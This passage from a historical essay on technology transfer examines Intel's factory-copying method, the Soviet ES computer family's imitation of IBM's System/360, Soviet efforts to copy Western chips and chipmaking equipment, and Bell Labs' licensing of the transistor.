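The rule also lets a firm transfer knowledge it doesn't know it has. It would have kept the laser's capacitor next to the electrode without anybody mentioning inductance. But copying by eye is unreliable, as the British group found when its apparently exact copy of a working laser did not run. Intel therefore compared measurements at four levels: the gases, temperatures and power going into each machine, the result of each step, the behaviour of small test structures, and the finished chip. If a reading differed,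 engineers had to find the cause rather than compensate for it. Running the machine for longer would thicken a film that came out too thin, for example, but the film might then differ in another property that nobody was measuring.

Later improvements went into all the sites together, normally within a week, so one plant's discovery helped the others. Intel reported that two new 0.5-micron factories matched the yield of the development line from the start. Intel was describing its own method and comparing different generations of technology, so other changes may have contributed. Still, its account is consistent with Hatch and Mowery's finding about identical equipment and with the experience of Multiplex Electronics, which took about six years to fully adopt a similar policy.

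This kind of copying requires a working original that engineers can measure, suppliers willing to sell the same machines, and colleagues at the first site who will answer questions, none of which a competitor gets by buying the finished chip.

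## The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

Soviet-bloc engineers set out to match IBM's System/360 without any of the help that Intel's factories gave one another. They aimed at functional duplication, which means building a product that does what the original does without copying its parts or production methods. They called the resulting family of computers the Unified System, or ES, but it is also known as Ryad (Russian for "row"). Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, described it as "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. A year later Goodman qualified this, writing that the ES machines could run IBM's instructions and programs, but that their makers had not copied IBM's components or manufacturing techniques in any detail.

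### Soviet computers before the copy

Soviet computing began close to the state of the art. The MESM, which began operating in 1951, was the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, two years after Britain's first. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of American press coverage, cites a front-page New York Times headline from 1955: "Soviet Electronic Brain Equals Best in U.S., Americans Find".

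Both countries first used computers for scientific calculation, but in the late 1950s American firms discovered that offices would pay for machines to keep their records. This created a demand for large memories, fast printers and programs that ordinary staff could use. Soviet institutes mostly kept to scientific calculation. Their best machine, the BESM-6, went into production in 1965, and until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. The BESM-6 roughly matched the American CDC 3600 but was much weaker than the CDC 6600 of 1963–64. Its slow memory and unreliable peripherals (printers, card readers and storage devices) limited it further.

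Soviet computers of different types also couldn't run each other's programs. The first attempt to fix this was the Ural-10 series, three machines of increasing power from a design bureau in Penza under Bashir Rameev. Users who outgrew a small model were supposed to be able to move to a larger one without rewriting all their programs. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, argues that Rameev arrived at this idea independently and outlined it a year and a half before IBM published anything similar. But Goodman found the machines hard to program and badly suited to record-keeping, and they were only partly compatible with each other. Przhijalkovskiy, in the last part of his *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, puts their total output at 325. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

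A different ministry began another computer family, ASVT, in 1966 and 1967. Two of its three models used System/360's instructions in the first serious Soviet attempt to run a Western computer's programs. The attempt failed, which Goodman blames on inexperience and inadequate circuits. East Germany's R-21, which also followed IBM, failed for much the same reason, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), a secret study later released.

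### Choosing between IBM and its imitators

A computer's architecture is the part of its design that a programmer has to know, such as the instructions it obeys and the way it stores data. In January 1967 a Soviet commission under the academician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture for the new family of computers. The main reason was software, according to the opening part of the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's chief designer from 1977 to 1990. A compatible machine could run programs that IBM and its customers had already written, and the Soviet Union was severely short of software. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn told officials that the country's whole stock was roughly where America's had been in 1960. Soviet mathematicians also found that System/360 programs needed only a third to two thirds of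 the memory that similar BESM-6 programs did.

The Soviet government ordered development to begin at the end of 1967, and East European countries joined over the next year or so. According to an American intelligence report in the National Security Archive, the planners may have gambled that better relations with Western Europe would bring in the know-how they needed.

In 1969 Rameev, by then a deputy chief designer of the ES computer family, proposed switching from IBM's architecture to a similar one from the American company RCA, which ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany used under licence. The Soviet Union already had some of these computers, and the European firms were ready to help develop a Soviet version. Rameev's opponents replied that much of the work on IBM's design was already done, and that IBM's software was better and could be obtained despite the American embargo. V.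 K. Levin, who led the 1967 pilot project, adds in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that the documents for IBM's system were much more complete, and that Soviet bookshops even sold translated IBM manuals. The government looked into licences from ICL and Siemens, but the foreign currency wasn't available in time. In December 1969 it confirmed the choice of IBM.

Levin thinks people have made too much of this dispute, since the rival systems were so alike. The designs may have been alike, but ICL and Siemens could have supplied engineers to answer questions, while IBM's system was available mainly on paper. The experience of the laser and sapphire laboratories suggests that lacking such help could delay a project by years, though nobody can say how much the Europeans would have given.

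### What IBM had besides the design

The computer described in the documents depended on how IBM was organized. IBM made circuits in its own plants, so it could develop a computer and its components together. The ES designers worked under the Ministry of Radio Industry and relied on a separate electronics ministry for their chips.

IBM's salesmen had supplied offices with punched-card equipment long before they sold computers, and most customers needed somebody to show them how to use the new machines. Goodman attributes IBM's large market share more to the quality of this service than to technical superiority. American manufacturers also often got ideas for improvements from their customers. A customer whose computer kept failing could withhold payment, sue or buy from somebody else, so the manufacturer had a good reason to find the fault.

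Soviet users had none of these options. Before the ES machines came, they had to employ their own engineers and hoard spare parts. The engineers modified the hardware to keep it running, so two computers of the same model might eventually be unable to run the same program. The ES programme tried to set up central maintenance, but a repair that took hours or days in the United States could still take a year. Most complaints got lost in the bureaucracy, so designers learned much less from the machines in use than IBM did.

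### Manuals, microcode and operating systems

The first prototypes, of the small ES-1020, appeared at exhibitions in Bulgaria and Poland in 1971. The Minsk factory made a small initial batch, and within two months the machines were back there for "redesign".

The CIA suspected that the trouble came partly from copying too literally. In most System/360 models, each instruction starts a stored sequence of smaller steps, called microcode, which opens and closes paths through the circuits. IBM had written its microcode for hybrid circuits, in which separate transistors sit together on a small module. The ES machines used integrated circuits, with several transistors on one chip, and the Soviet versions worked at different speeds. A step that gave IBM's circuits enough time to settle might be too short for the Soviet ones, or longer than they needed. The CIA judged IBM's microcode "practically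 useless" on them. There was some evidence that the ES-1020's designers had tried to use it anyway, and software developers had to visit the first customers to rewrite programs that controlled the flow of data. The designers eventually wrote their own microcode, which produced the same results as IBM's.

The manuals were more useful, because they specified what each instruction had to do and left the engineer to decide how. This is probably why the CIA concluded that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, had helped the ES developers more than acquiring and studying IBM's hardware. The hardware may have looked less useful than it could have been because it came late. In the second part of the *Essay*, Levin recalls that the programme's main institute in Moscow did not get its first System/360, a second-hand one, running until 1971, when the ES-1020 was already at the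 prototype stage. Some of the institute's programmers had gone to East Germany the year before to practise on an IBM machine.

An operating system is the program that manages a computer's memory, storage and jobs. IBM's were well documented, and a bloc computer with a similar enough architecture could run them. Even so, Western experts estimated that the bloc took about as long to adapt them as IBM had taken to write them. The CIA gives three causes. Differences between the IBM and ES hardware produced innumerable small problems that somebody had to find. Young programmers found the work tedious and uncreative. And people can't easily learn from reading how to assemble and test a large software system. The Soviet programmers understood the software at least superficially within a year or two of its release, but they made no significant improvements to it, and the CIA thought they didn't really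 appreciate why IBM had structured it that way.

Levin remembers the young programmers differently, saying that recruiting graduates from two Moscow institutions was decisive in getting the software to work. Both accounts can be true if the work was dull but went to the people best able to do it.

Although the bloc took as long as IBM, it would presumably have taken longer without IBM's documents, because Soviet programmers had never produced an operating system of this size. Once they finished, their users could also draw on software that had cost IBM and its customers several billion dollars. Users were slow to do so because documentation and support were poor. The commands also stayed in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

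### One architecture, four teams

Separate organisations designed the main ES models, so comparing the models comes close to comparing the teams. The speed and output figures below come from Przhijalkovskiy, whose production count leaves out the East German machines.

| Model | Designed in | Design finished | Operations per second | Number made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | Minsk | 1971 | 20,000 | 755 |
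| ES-1030 | Yerevan | 1972 | 70,000 | 436 |
| ES-1040 | Karl-Marx-Stadt (East Germany) | 1973 | 250,000 | not counted |
| ES-1050 | Moscow | 1973 | 450,000 | 87 |

The ES-1050 departed furthest from IBM's engineering. IBM's nearest equivalent reached its speed with a conventional type of circuit, probably thanks to production skills that the Soviet factories lacked. The Moscow designers instead used emitter-coupled logic, which is inherently very fast but runs extremely hot. They mounted it on circuit boards with 12 layers of wiring. American designers typically used no more than four layers for the same number of such components, because each extra layer is another chance to ruin the board.

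Western journals had published a lot about the advantages of multilayer boards. The CIA thought the Soviet designers had probably followed this literature and may not have noticed that American engineers were losing their enthusiasm as the yield problems became clear. This was a guess, but a plausible one, because engineers seldom write articles about ideas they have given up on. A reader abroad can therefore go on believing in an idea for years after people in the industry have heard that it isn't worthwhile. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or didn't work at all, for long periods after installation. The cabinet had room for about three times as many boards as the machine needed, which suggests that the designers may have meant it as a step towards something larger, in which case the ambitious boards were less of a mistake than they seem.

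The East German ES-1040 did much better. It ran an unmodified IBM operating system and application programs without problems, whereas Hungarian users failed to get a System/360 program to run on an ES-1020. The East German team matched IBM's behaviour most closely and was also the most capable of designing for itself. The ES-1040's logic for handling instructions didn't seem to come from any comparable Western machine, and the circuit board and its connectors were the team's own work. CIA analysts who examined a board rated the craftsmanship close to Western standards and thought the board denser than the computer required, perhaps out of a taste for elegance. The East Germans had experience of careful fabrication from earlier computers, including the failed R-21, and better access to Western technology through West Germany. Their chip supply was only partly different, since the ES-1040 contained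 both Soviet and East German chips.

The Soviet Union had a similar contrast between its Yerevan institute and its Kazan plant. The Yerevan institute designed the ES-1030 and used plated wire for one of its small memories, a technology it knew from an earlier computer but that Soviet factories had trouble producing. Production moved to Kazan, where the plant later developed a successor, the ES-1033, with faster methods for most instructions and built-in fault checks. The CIA rated Kazan's engineering above Yerevan's, and the Soviet Union made 2,300 ES-1033s. Kazan's engineers don't deserve all the credit, though, because they were working a few years later and had better chips.

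### A lag that grew

The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc's general-purpose computers were about seven years behind the West's in the mid-1970s. It forecast that the gap would widen and that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of roughly 15 years. An earlier CIA memorandum, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, described the RYAD programme as at least three years behind schedule.

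Przhijalkovskiy, who had no reason to side with the CIA, agrees that the gap grew and blames chips. By 1984 IBM's largest computers, and those of the compatible manufacturers Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi, used large-scale integrated circuits that designers could adapt to a particular machine. Soviet industry could not mass-produce such circuits, so part of the third ES generation never appeared. The ES-1087, the first ES computer to use experimental versions of these circuits, passed its official tests in 1988, but the Penza factory declined to produce it. The CIA was therefore right that the gap grew, but whether it reached 15 years depends on whether one counts the best prototype or the machine that an ordinary institute had.

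### Other explanations for the lag

Incentives, as well as missing know-how, could have caused these problems. Soviet planners usually judged a computer factory first by how many processors it made, then by its peripherals, and hardly at all by customer satisfaction. A manager who did unusually well could expect a higher target the next year, and one who introduced a new model risked missing the current target. These incentives explain the bad service, and perhaps why installations received little more than half the memory that planners had intended. They don't explain the problems with the ES-1050's boards, whose designers were too ambitious rather than too cautious. East German factories also had plan targets, yet they still produced the ES-1040.

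The Ministry of Defence also had the final say on accepting designs, although it bought no more than 20% of the computers. Przhijalkovskiy believes its rules made the machines heavier, more expensive and slower to develop, and hindered exchanges with foreign partners. Levin thinks the rules improved quality, but admits that reliability "leaved much to be desired".

Peripherals were the weakest part of the family. In 1973 customers could order only about half of the devices the programme had announced, and most of those were comparable to IBM's products of the mid-1960s. Another CIA paper attributes the problem to years of neglect of the industries that made business machines and communications equipment. This is another example of the know-how explanation, since those industries hadn't had the practice that IBM's punched-card factories had.

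*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) puts more weight on Western export controls, and argues that the controls and the Soviet response to them together widened the gap far more than either side expected. The controls kept IBM from offering the help that a licensee gets, and made even a second-hand computer hard to obtain. They did little to stop documents and software, which were available from thousands of IBM users around the world. The Soviet government added to the isolation by restricting its own specialists' travel. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that officials feared computers might help opponents of the state or loosen its control of information, and that this fear limited people's access to computers.

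The ES-1020 went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries. The late start probably explains more of that gap than any of these factors, since almost three years had passed before the Soviet government ordered work to begin. The Soviet military could have pressed for better computers much earlier but had other priorities. The late start can't explain why the bloc saved so little time once work began, even with IBM's finished design to consult, or why it then fell further behind.

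### RCA and the Japanese manufacturers

Other producers followed the same architecture without falling so far behind. RCA had a model of its Spectra 70 family on the market in late 1965, about a year after IBM announced System/360. That model was the first large commercial computer to make heavy use of integrated circuits. Goodman calls the Japanese the most successful of the producers that followed IBM's architecture. These companies hoped that customers with IBM programs could easily switch to their machines. RCA's plan failed commercially, and the company left the computer business in 1971.

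Still, RCA's speed and the Japanese firms' success show that following IBM's architecture did not in itself cause a long technical lag, and suggest that a producer with good engineers of its own didn't need IBM's. The comparison doesn't show which Soviet weakness mattered most, because RCA and the Japanese firms differed from the Soviet industry in almost every respect. They had strong electronics industries behind them, dealt freely with American suppliers and had to win customers from IBM.

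RCA also had an easier task. Its computers shared IBM's ordinary instructions, but not the privileged ones that an operating system uses to control the machine, so they couldn't run IBM's operating systems unmodified. RCA's speed therefore doesn't show how long it takes to adapt one.

The East German ES-1040 and the Soviet ES-1050 make a narrower and more useful comparison, because both teams worked in planned economies, under the same embargo, towards the same architecture and partly with the same chips. The East Germans had more experience in fabrication and closer contact with the West, but two machines are too few to show which mattered more.

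### Was copying the mistake?

Some Soviet designers thought from the beginning that the plan was wrong. Viktor Glushkov, the head of the cybernetics institute in Kiev, was the only opponent when the 1967 commission chose IBM. That October he and Rameev wrote to the ministry that System/360 was already falling behind, and that copying it meant building computers for the 1970s to the technical standards of the early 1960s. They wanted a compatible family based on Soviet experience that also took account of foreign work. Malinovsky agrees with them. He considers the Ural machines competitive with System/360 and thinks their small library of programs would have grown as they gained users.

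Cappiello argues more broadly that the decision crippled a field containing some of the country's best scientists and left the field dependent on the country's adversaries for progress. She quotes Mikhail Sulim, the official who had launched the ES project, as saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". It isn't clear which two paths he meant. Sulim had backed Rameev's proposal in 1969 to switch to the ICL and Siemens line, so he may have regretted choosing IBM over other foreign models, rather than following a foreign model at all.

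Levin answers that there was no adequate Soviet alternative to drop. The leading institutes were busy with their existing computers, and nobody in the country had seriously tried to write comparable system software. Sergei Lebedev, who created the BESM line, saw little advantage in making large and small machines compatible, because he expected them to solve different kinds of problem. Levin and Przhijalkovskiy were defending their own life's work, and Malinovsky that of colleagues he admired, so the production figures are a useful check on their accounts. The Soviet and Bulgarian factories made 16,919 ES computers. Soviet factories made 454 BESM-6 computers and were still producing them in 1977, ten years after the decision that supposedly ended such designs. Work also continued on other large scientific computers, such as the Elbrus series.

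Glushkov and Rameev were wrong to predict that IBM's architecture would be obsolete in the 1970s. IBM kept developing it, and about 1,500 ES users later moved to cheap second-hand IBM machines, which would have made little sense if their old programs had become worthless. They were right that a country copying another's designs has to wait for them. Goodman found that by the late 1970s the Soviet leadership had few ideas of its own about computers and had to see what the Americans did before taking the next step. A domestic family of computers would have kept more engineers in practice at deciding what to build, but it would still have needed chips, disks, printers and repairmen from the same industries. The BESM-6, a wholly Soviet design, had already been held back by its memory and peripherals.

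## Soviet chipmaking with foreign samples and machines

The engineers who built the ES computers could work from IBM's manuals, but Soviet chipmakers had nothing comparable. Although the circuit on a finished chip is visible under a microscope, most of a chipmaker's know-how concerns the manufacturing process, which the Soviet Union had to work out largely by itself.

### Zelenograd

On 8 August 1962 the Soviet leadership decreed a centre for microelectronics in a new town outside Moscow, soon renamed Zelenograd. Institutes for circuits, materials and production equipment were to sit side by side, each with an experimental plant, and pass their results to factories elsewhere. According to Malashevich and Malashevich, in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, the centre employed 12,800 people by 1971.

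Two American engineers helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to support the idea. Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr had spied for the Soviet Union during the war, and by the late 1950s they were running a small design group in Leningrad under the names Filipp Staros and Joseph Berg. Khrushchev visited them in May 1962. They showed him a computer that fitted on a desk, but he was more impressed by a radio small enough to go in his ear, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alexander Shokin* (2013). Shokin's father, also called Alexander, was the minister who ran the Soviet electronics industry for almost 25 years.

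People disagree about how much the two Americans contributed. The Computer History Museum's *An Evening Tracing Cold War Spying*, which presents the writer Steven Usdin's research, credits them with building Zelenograd with Khrushchev's support. Malashevich and Malashevich reply that Shokin had planned the centre and arranged the visit to get it approved. Shokin's son says the Americans had nothing to do with planar technology, which became the basis of the industry. This method uses a series of masks to build a whole circuit into the flat surface of a silicon wafer. Staros's group had instead made its devices small by taking transistors out of their cases and packing them together on a board.

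But one of the first institute directors at Zelenograd, who otherwise mocked Staros's reputation, recalled that Staros had trained the institute's specialists in Leningrad and given it four machines for depositing thin films. He thought the institute would have lost two or three years without this help. The Americans therefore seem to have mattered as persuaders and early teachers, though the thin films they taught people to make did not become the main technology. Staros wanted to direct the centre but became deputy director instead, and he lost that post in 1964.

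### An order to copy one chip

The historian Chris Miller tells the best-known story about Soviet chipmaking in *Chip War* (2022). Boris Malin, a semiconductor specialist, returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits that Texas Instruments sold. Shokin examined it under his microscope and told Malin and his colleagues to copy it "one-for-one" within three months.

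CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* describes the work the order required. Malin's department opened the case, traced the pattern of transistors and resistors, examined the layers under a microscope and turned the results into working drawings. Making the chip was harder, because it took more than 300 operations and a team of 250 people had to learn all of them from scratch. They worked hardest on lithography, and also had to build machines to wash the wafers, coat them with resist and oxidise them. Organising pilot production took until 1965, which agrees with the dates Shokin's son gives. A factory near Moscow started real production only in 1969, seven years after Texas Instruments. By 1970 several Soviet factories could already make a more useful type of circuit.

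Miller thinks copying was the wrong strategy even when it worked. He told Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* that "copying left them behind the curve because Silicon Valley made such rapid progress". Malashevich and Malashevich, one of whom works for the Zelenograd chipmaker Angstrem, object that exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and equipment were different. They say engineers sometimes made a chip that did the same job in another way, sometimes designed their own, and always had to develop the production process themselves. One institute began a family of circuits printed on ceramic from only photographs of IBM's.

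These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Miller mostly describes how the ministry chose its products, while the Soviet-side sources describe the work of making them. Malin's team, for example, was told to copy but had to invent most of the factory it needed to do so.

The main disagreement is over how far Soviet chipmaking lagged. Malashevich and Malashevich put Zelenograd's lag between 1964 and 1980 at zero to three years. They write that Angstrem brought out a 4K DRAM in 1975, a year after Intel, and a 64K DRAM in 1979, at practically the same time as Intel. According to the CIA's 1985 survey of Soviet computing, the 64K chip was probably in sample production by the early 1980s, and the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reports that engineers were still struggling with its low yields. Both accounts may be right, because a laboratory can have a working 64K chip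 years before a factory can make it in quantity. Malashevich and Malashevich concede that Soviet output was far below foreign levels.

### The 155 series

The Soviet 155 series of chips, used in the ES-1020 and ES-1030 computers, was copied from Texas Instruments' 7400 family of simple logic chips. Each Soviet chip had the same pin layout as its American counterpart and nominally the same performance. The CIA compared the circuit diagrams in successive descriptions of the computers.

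The first Soviet diagrams were identical to the American ones, but production problems followed. In a 7400 circuit, two output transistors take turns, one pulling the output voltage up and the other pulling it down. The one that pulls it down is prone to saturation, a buildup of charge that makes it slow to switch off. American manufacturers solved this problem in modern circuits of this type by adding gold to the silicon, which makes the surplus charge disappear faster. The gold must enter only one part of the chip, so the manufacturer needs good control of masking and of diffusion, the heating step that drives atoms into the silicon.

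Later Soviet diagrams show an extra transistor that keeps the output transistor from saturating. It made the chips about as fast as the basic American ones. Texas Instruments also used an extra transistor, but in a high-speed version that ran almost twice as fast as the basic chips. The Soviet factories were using a more complicated circuit to get the ordinary speed. The CIA concluded in 1980 that Soviet masking and diffusion were about five to seven years behind American methods.

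That estimate is an inference from a diagram, and the CIA says the Soviet designers may instead have borrowed the arrangement from an older Western circuit, perhaps one of Sylvania's. Still, the case illustrates what a sample leaves out. Gold doesn't appear in a circuit diagram because it isn't a component. A chemist could find it in the chip, but would have had much more trouble working out the temperatures and times needed to put it in the right place. Texas Instruments had presumably written those down, so much of the missing knowledge was probably codified but unavailable. It would have been harder for the company to write down how to keep a furnace steady enough to use them.

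### Buying the machines

To reproduce the manufacturing process, the Soviet Union tried to acquire the machines that carried it out. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes for doing this. One looked for single items to study and copy, and obtained about 700 embargoed products a year in the late 1970s. The other bought in bulk for production lines, often using dummy companies and false export papers. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, covering every stage from preparing materials to final testing. Illegal purchases in one early year included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 diffusion furnaces and 10 mask aligners, which line up each new pattern with the layers below.

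The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought these machines were largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985. In a survey the same year, the CIA also put the lead in microprocessors at four to six years, but expected it to grow. The update was a public document meant to persuade Western countries to guard their technology better, which was a reason to emphasise what the purchases had achieved. It also can't separate the effect of the machines from that of ten more years of practice by Soviet engineers.

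Soviet engineers did learn from some of these machines. In the mid-1970s their factories moved to wafers 76 mm across, which were too thick to score reliably with a diamond before breaking them into chips, so they needed a laser scriber. A team in Gorky tried to design one but couldn't get the moving table right, and the ministry gave the job to Planar, an enterprise in Minsk. Planar copied an American machine, made by Electroglas, with a table that floats on a cushion of air. Shokin's son, who designed lasers for such equipment, says the rest of the machine was ordinary and the main difficulty was working out how to manufacture the table. Planar then used the table in its own steppers, the lithography machines that expose a wafer one small area at a time. Shokin's son adds that copying depends first of all on having engineers who know the subject, which is close to what Cohen and Levinthal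 meant by absorptive capacity.

### Materials, instruments and yields

A complete factory could fail for lack of good materials. The Soviet Union bought one from Japan to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The Japanese handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976 with extensive documentation. According to the CIA's 1985 survey, the plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet base metals, not the Japanese equipment. Chips are at least as sensitive to impurities as plated-wire memory. Before 1980 the Soviet Union imported hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, and when Western governments restricted the sales, it kept buying through intermediaries. This suggests that its own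 silicon was too scarce or not good enough.

Engineers also needed instruments to find out what had gone wrong. The CIA's *USSR: Production of Electronic Instruments* reports that they often couldn't get modern, high-quality ones, which lowered their productivity and sometimes limited the quality of their work. The Soviet Union therefore bought or stole testers, and copied at least one design, an American memory-chip tester. Soviet officials estimated that this saved several hundred man-years of development.

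The CIA's 1987 study found that a Soviet manager's main challenge was getting equipment, materials and labour, whereas an American manager with dependable suppliers spent much of the day learning about customers and technology. Soviet deliveries were often late or of poor quality. Machines bought through a dummy company must have been especially hard to keep running, because the buyer could hardly ask the manufacturer for a technician or a spare part.

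In 1987 the CIA described Soviet chip yields as far below Western ones. It cited an estimate that the same Soviet factory space could produce more than ten times as many chips with American processes and equipment. The estimate covers methods and machines together, so we can't tell from it how much know-how alone would have raised output.

Low output also made yields harder to improve. American manufacturers told the CIA that producing in large volumes let them quickly find which steps were ruining their chips. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Irwin and Klenow found that the cost of making DRAMs fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. If the same rate applied, and Soviet cumulative output was also 100 to 1,000 times smaller, a Soviet chip would have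 cost roughly four to nine times as much to make. This is only a rough guide, because the non-communist total covers many firms.

### Copying a moving target

Even a country that copies every chip perfectly stays behind if it can't start until the original is on sale. Suppose a new generation of American chips appears every three years, and the Soviet Union takes six years from each release to mass-produce a copy. The table gives the year each generation enters production.

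| Generation | American original | Copy, with a separate team for each generation | Copy, with one team taking each in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 24 |

With enough teams to copy successive generations in parallel, the lag stays at six years. Dividing this copying time by the three years between generations gives a lag of two generations. If each generation of memory chip holds four times as much data as the one before, the copier's newest chip holds a sixteenth as much as the leader's. Halving the copying time would reduce the lag to one generation, but repeated copying would never eliminate it. With a single team, the lag grows by three years with each generation, from six years for the first to 15 for the fourth. The team could skip generations to keep up, but it would miss practice it might need for the next one.

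In 1987 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union took at least three years to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production, and that the United States was at least three to four years ahead in series production. Soviet copies of American microprocessors had appeared four to seven years after the originals.

Copying was also likely to take longer. The Office of the Secretary of Defense warned that newer chips would require engineers to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master more complex processing. Flamm (2024), reviewing Miller's *Chip War*, adds that chipmaking equipment and materials were becoming separate industries in the West, so anyone copying Western chips had to import a growing range of products.

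The argument assumes that the leader doesn't slow down and that the copier waits for the finished product. A country with strong research of its own can start earlier, as Angstrem must have done if its 64K chip really appeared alongside Intel's. Flamm points out that individual chip firms have also tried to follow the leader quickly and cheaply, usually with poor results, because the early entrants had already cut their costs through experience. He criticises Miller for leaving this out and treating the Soviet policy as one bureaucrat's poor judgement.

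### Was know-how the main problem?

Miller emphasizes markets. The United States had vast civilian demand for chips, which paid for research, and it had suppliers and cheap assembly plants abroad. Shokin's son agrees that an electronics industry can't survive on military orders alone, though he says the Soviet Union made about eight million television sets a year. So the Soviet Union had a civilian market, but it was much smaller and lacked computer buyers who could choose another supplier.

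Planning also hurt Soviet chipmaking. Design institutes and factories coordinated so badly that some products had to be redesigned before a factory could make them. Malashevich and Malashevich blame the decline after about 1980 mainly on a shortage of factory capacity. The ministry made Zelenograd's experimental plants produce chips in quantity, which left them little room to try new processes and materials. This fits Hatch and Mowery's finding that yields improve when engineers are free to run experiments.

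Secrecy kept engineers from hearing about each other's work, and the CIA says they duplicated a lot of it as a result. Ministries also guarded their equipment. The electronics ministry built crystal-growing machines for its own use, and the chemical ministry, which was supposed to supply laser crystals to the defence industry, had to press for the machines.

The effect of the export controls is harder to judge. Malashevich and Malashevich say the controls forced Soviet industry to make everything itself, because the intelligence services brought in too little for mass production. That is hard to accept for the later years, given the American figures on equipment. Miller thinks people overstate how much the controls slowed the Soviet Union, but Flamm points out that Miller calls similar restrictions on China devastating without explaining the difference.

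Most of these causes worked partly by keeping engineers from learning. Small orders meant less practice, secrecy left fewer colleagues to ask, and the embargo cut engineers off from their best teachers. Assigning each cause a separate share of the lag is therefore misleading. Tacit knowledge in the strict sense probably explains a modest part of the lag, since good metals, American process records and a few more testers would all have helped a great deal. Know-how in the broad sense explains much more. Malin's team had a sample and a leader who had studied in America, yet the country took seven years to get from the sample to a working factory line.

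### Where copying worked

The Soviet armed forces got much of what they wanted. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reports that copies of the 7400 family and its military version had been improving Soviet strategic and tactical weapons since the mid-1970s. Shokin's son says that Zelenograd's main purpose was the S-300 air defence system, ordered in 1966, and that the system used the same kind of logic chips as the ES computers. The evidence on microprocessors is weaker. In March 1985 the CIA had no firm case of a microprocessor in a particular Soviet weapon, but that September the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that many Soviet military systems used a modified copy of Intel's 8080A.

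Weapons suited the industry because they need few chips and their buyers care less about cost. Suppose a chip costs $5 to make and only 5% of them work, so each good one costs $100. A missile with 200 of these chips would contain $20,000 worth, which an army might accept, but nobody could sell a television with chips at that price. The Soviet military also put prototype chips into weapons, whereas the United States usually waited until chips were in full-scale production. This hid part of the Soviet lag, though the CIA thought it made later improvements to the chips and processes harder.

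Some analysts may therefore have underestimated the best Soviet work. Flamm writes that the CIA was dismissive of Soviet microelectronics, while the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, was more respectful. In the mid-1980s the agency found that typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow contained hidden Soviet devices that recorded what people typed. The design dated from the mid-1970s and reportedly used circuits that were state of the art for that time.

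## Chip transfers made with the owner's help

The Soviet Union copied chips without the cooperation of the firms that made them, while several other newcomers bought licences that came with training. Secrecy should cause little of the delay and expense when the owner wants a transfer to succeed, so the licensed transfers are better evidence of how hard the know-how itself is to pass on.

### Bell Labs teaches the transistor

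Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 and was soon teaching other firms to make it. The American broadcaster PBS gives two reasons. AT&T was facing an antitrust suit, and the head of Bell Labs wanted to show that it shared its inventions willingly. He also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor and AT&T to benefit.

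Bell Labs shared its knowledge in stages. In September 1951 it held a symposium for the American armed forces and their contractors. According to SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, a memoir by an engineer from Hughes Aircraft, Bell Labs shared its processing secrets only with companies that took out a patent licence.

Those companies attended a course at Bell Labs in April 1952. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, more than 100 people came from 40 companies, each of which had paid $25,000. The first part of EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* quotes Bell's own history, which counts 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. The visitors spent six days at the laboratories in New Jersey and two in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, had been producing transistors for six months. Bell Labs then published the proceedings, which engineers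 called "Ma Bell's Cookbook". The fee therefore covered the course, the factory visit and the book as well as the legal right to make transistors.

PBS reports that the visitors went home able to build their own transistors. EEJournal found that some of the companies never made semiconductors and that others later gave up, though a watchmaker such as Bulova may only have wanted to know what it could do with a transistor. Texas Instruments, then a small firm, announced a commercial silicon transistor in 1954. But it had also hired Gordon Teal, Bell Labs' expert on growing crystals, so its speed isn't a fair measure of what the course taught.

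Sony is a better case for judging how long a licensee needed. The Computer History Museum lists it among the companies at the 1952 symposium, but the last part of EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* gives a different account. Sony, then called Totsuko, was a small Tokyo company that made tape recorders. One of its founders, Masaru Ibuka, visited the United States in March 1952 but couldn't get a meeting about a licence. The company later signed a provisional agreement with Western Electric, but Japan's trade ministry thought transistors too complicated for such a small firm and delayed permission until a change of staff at the end of 1953.

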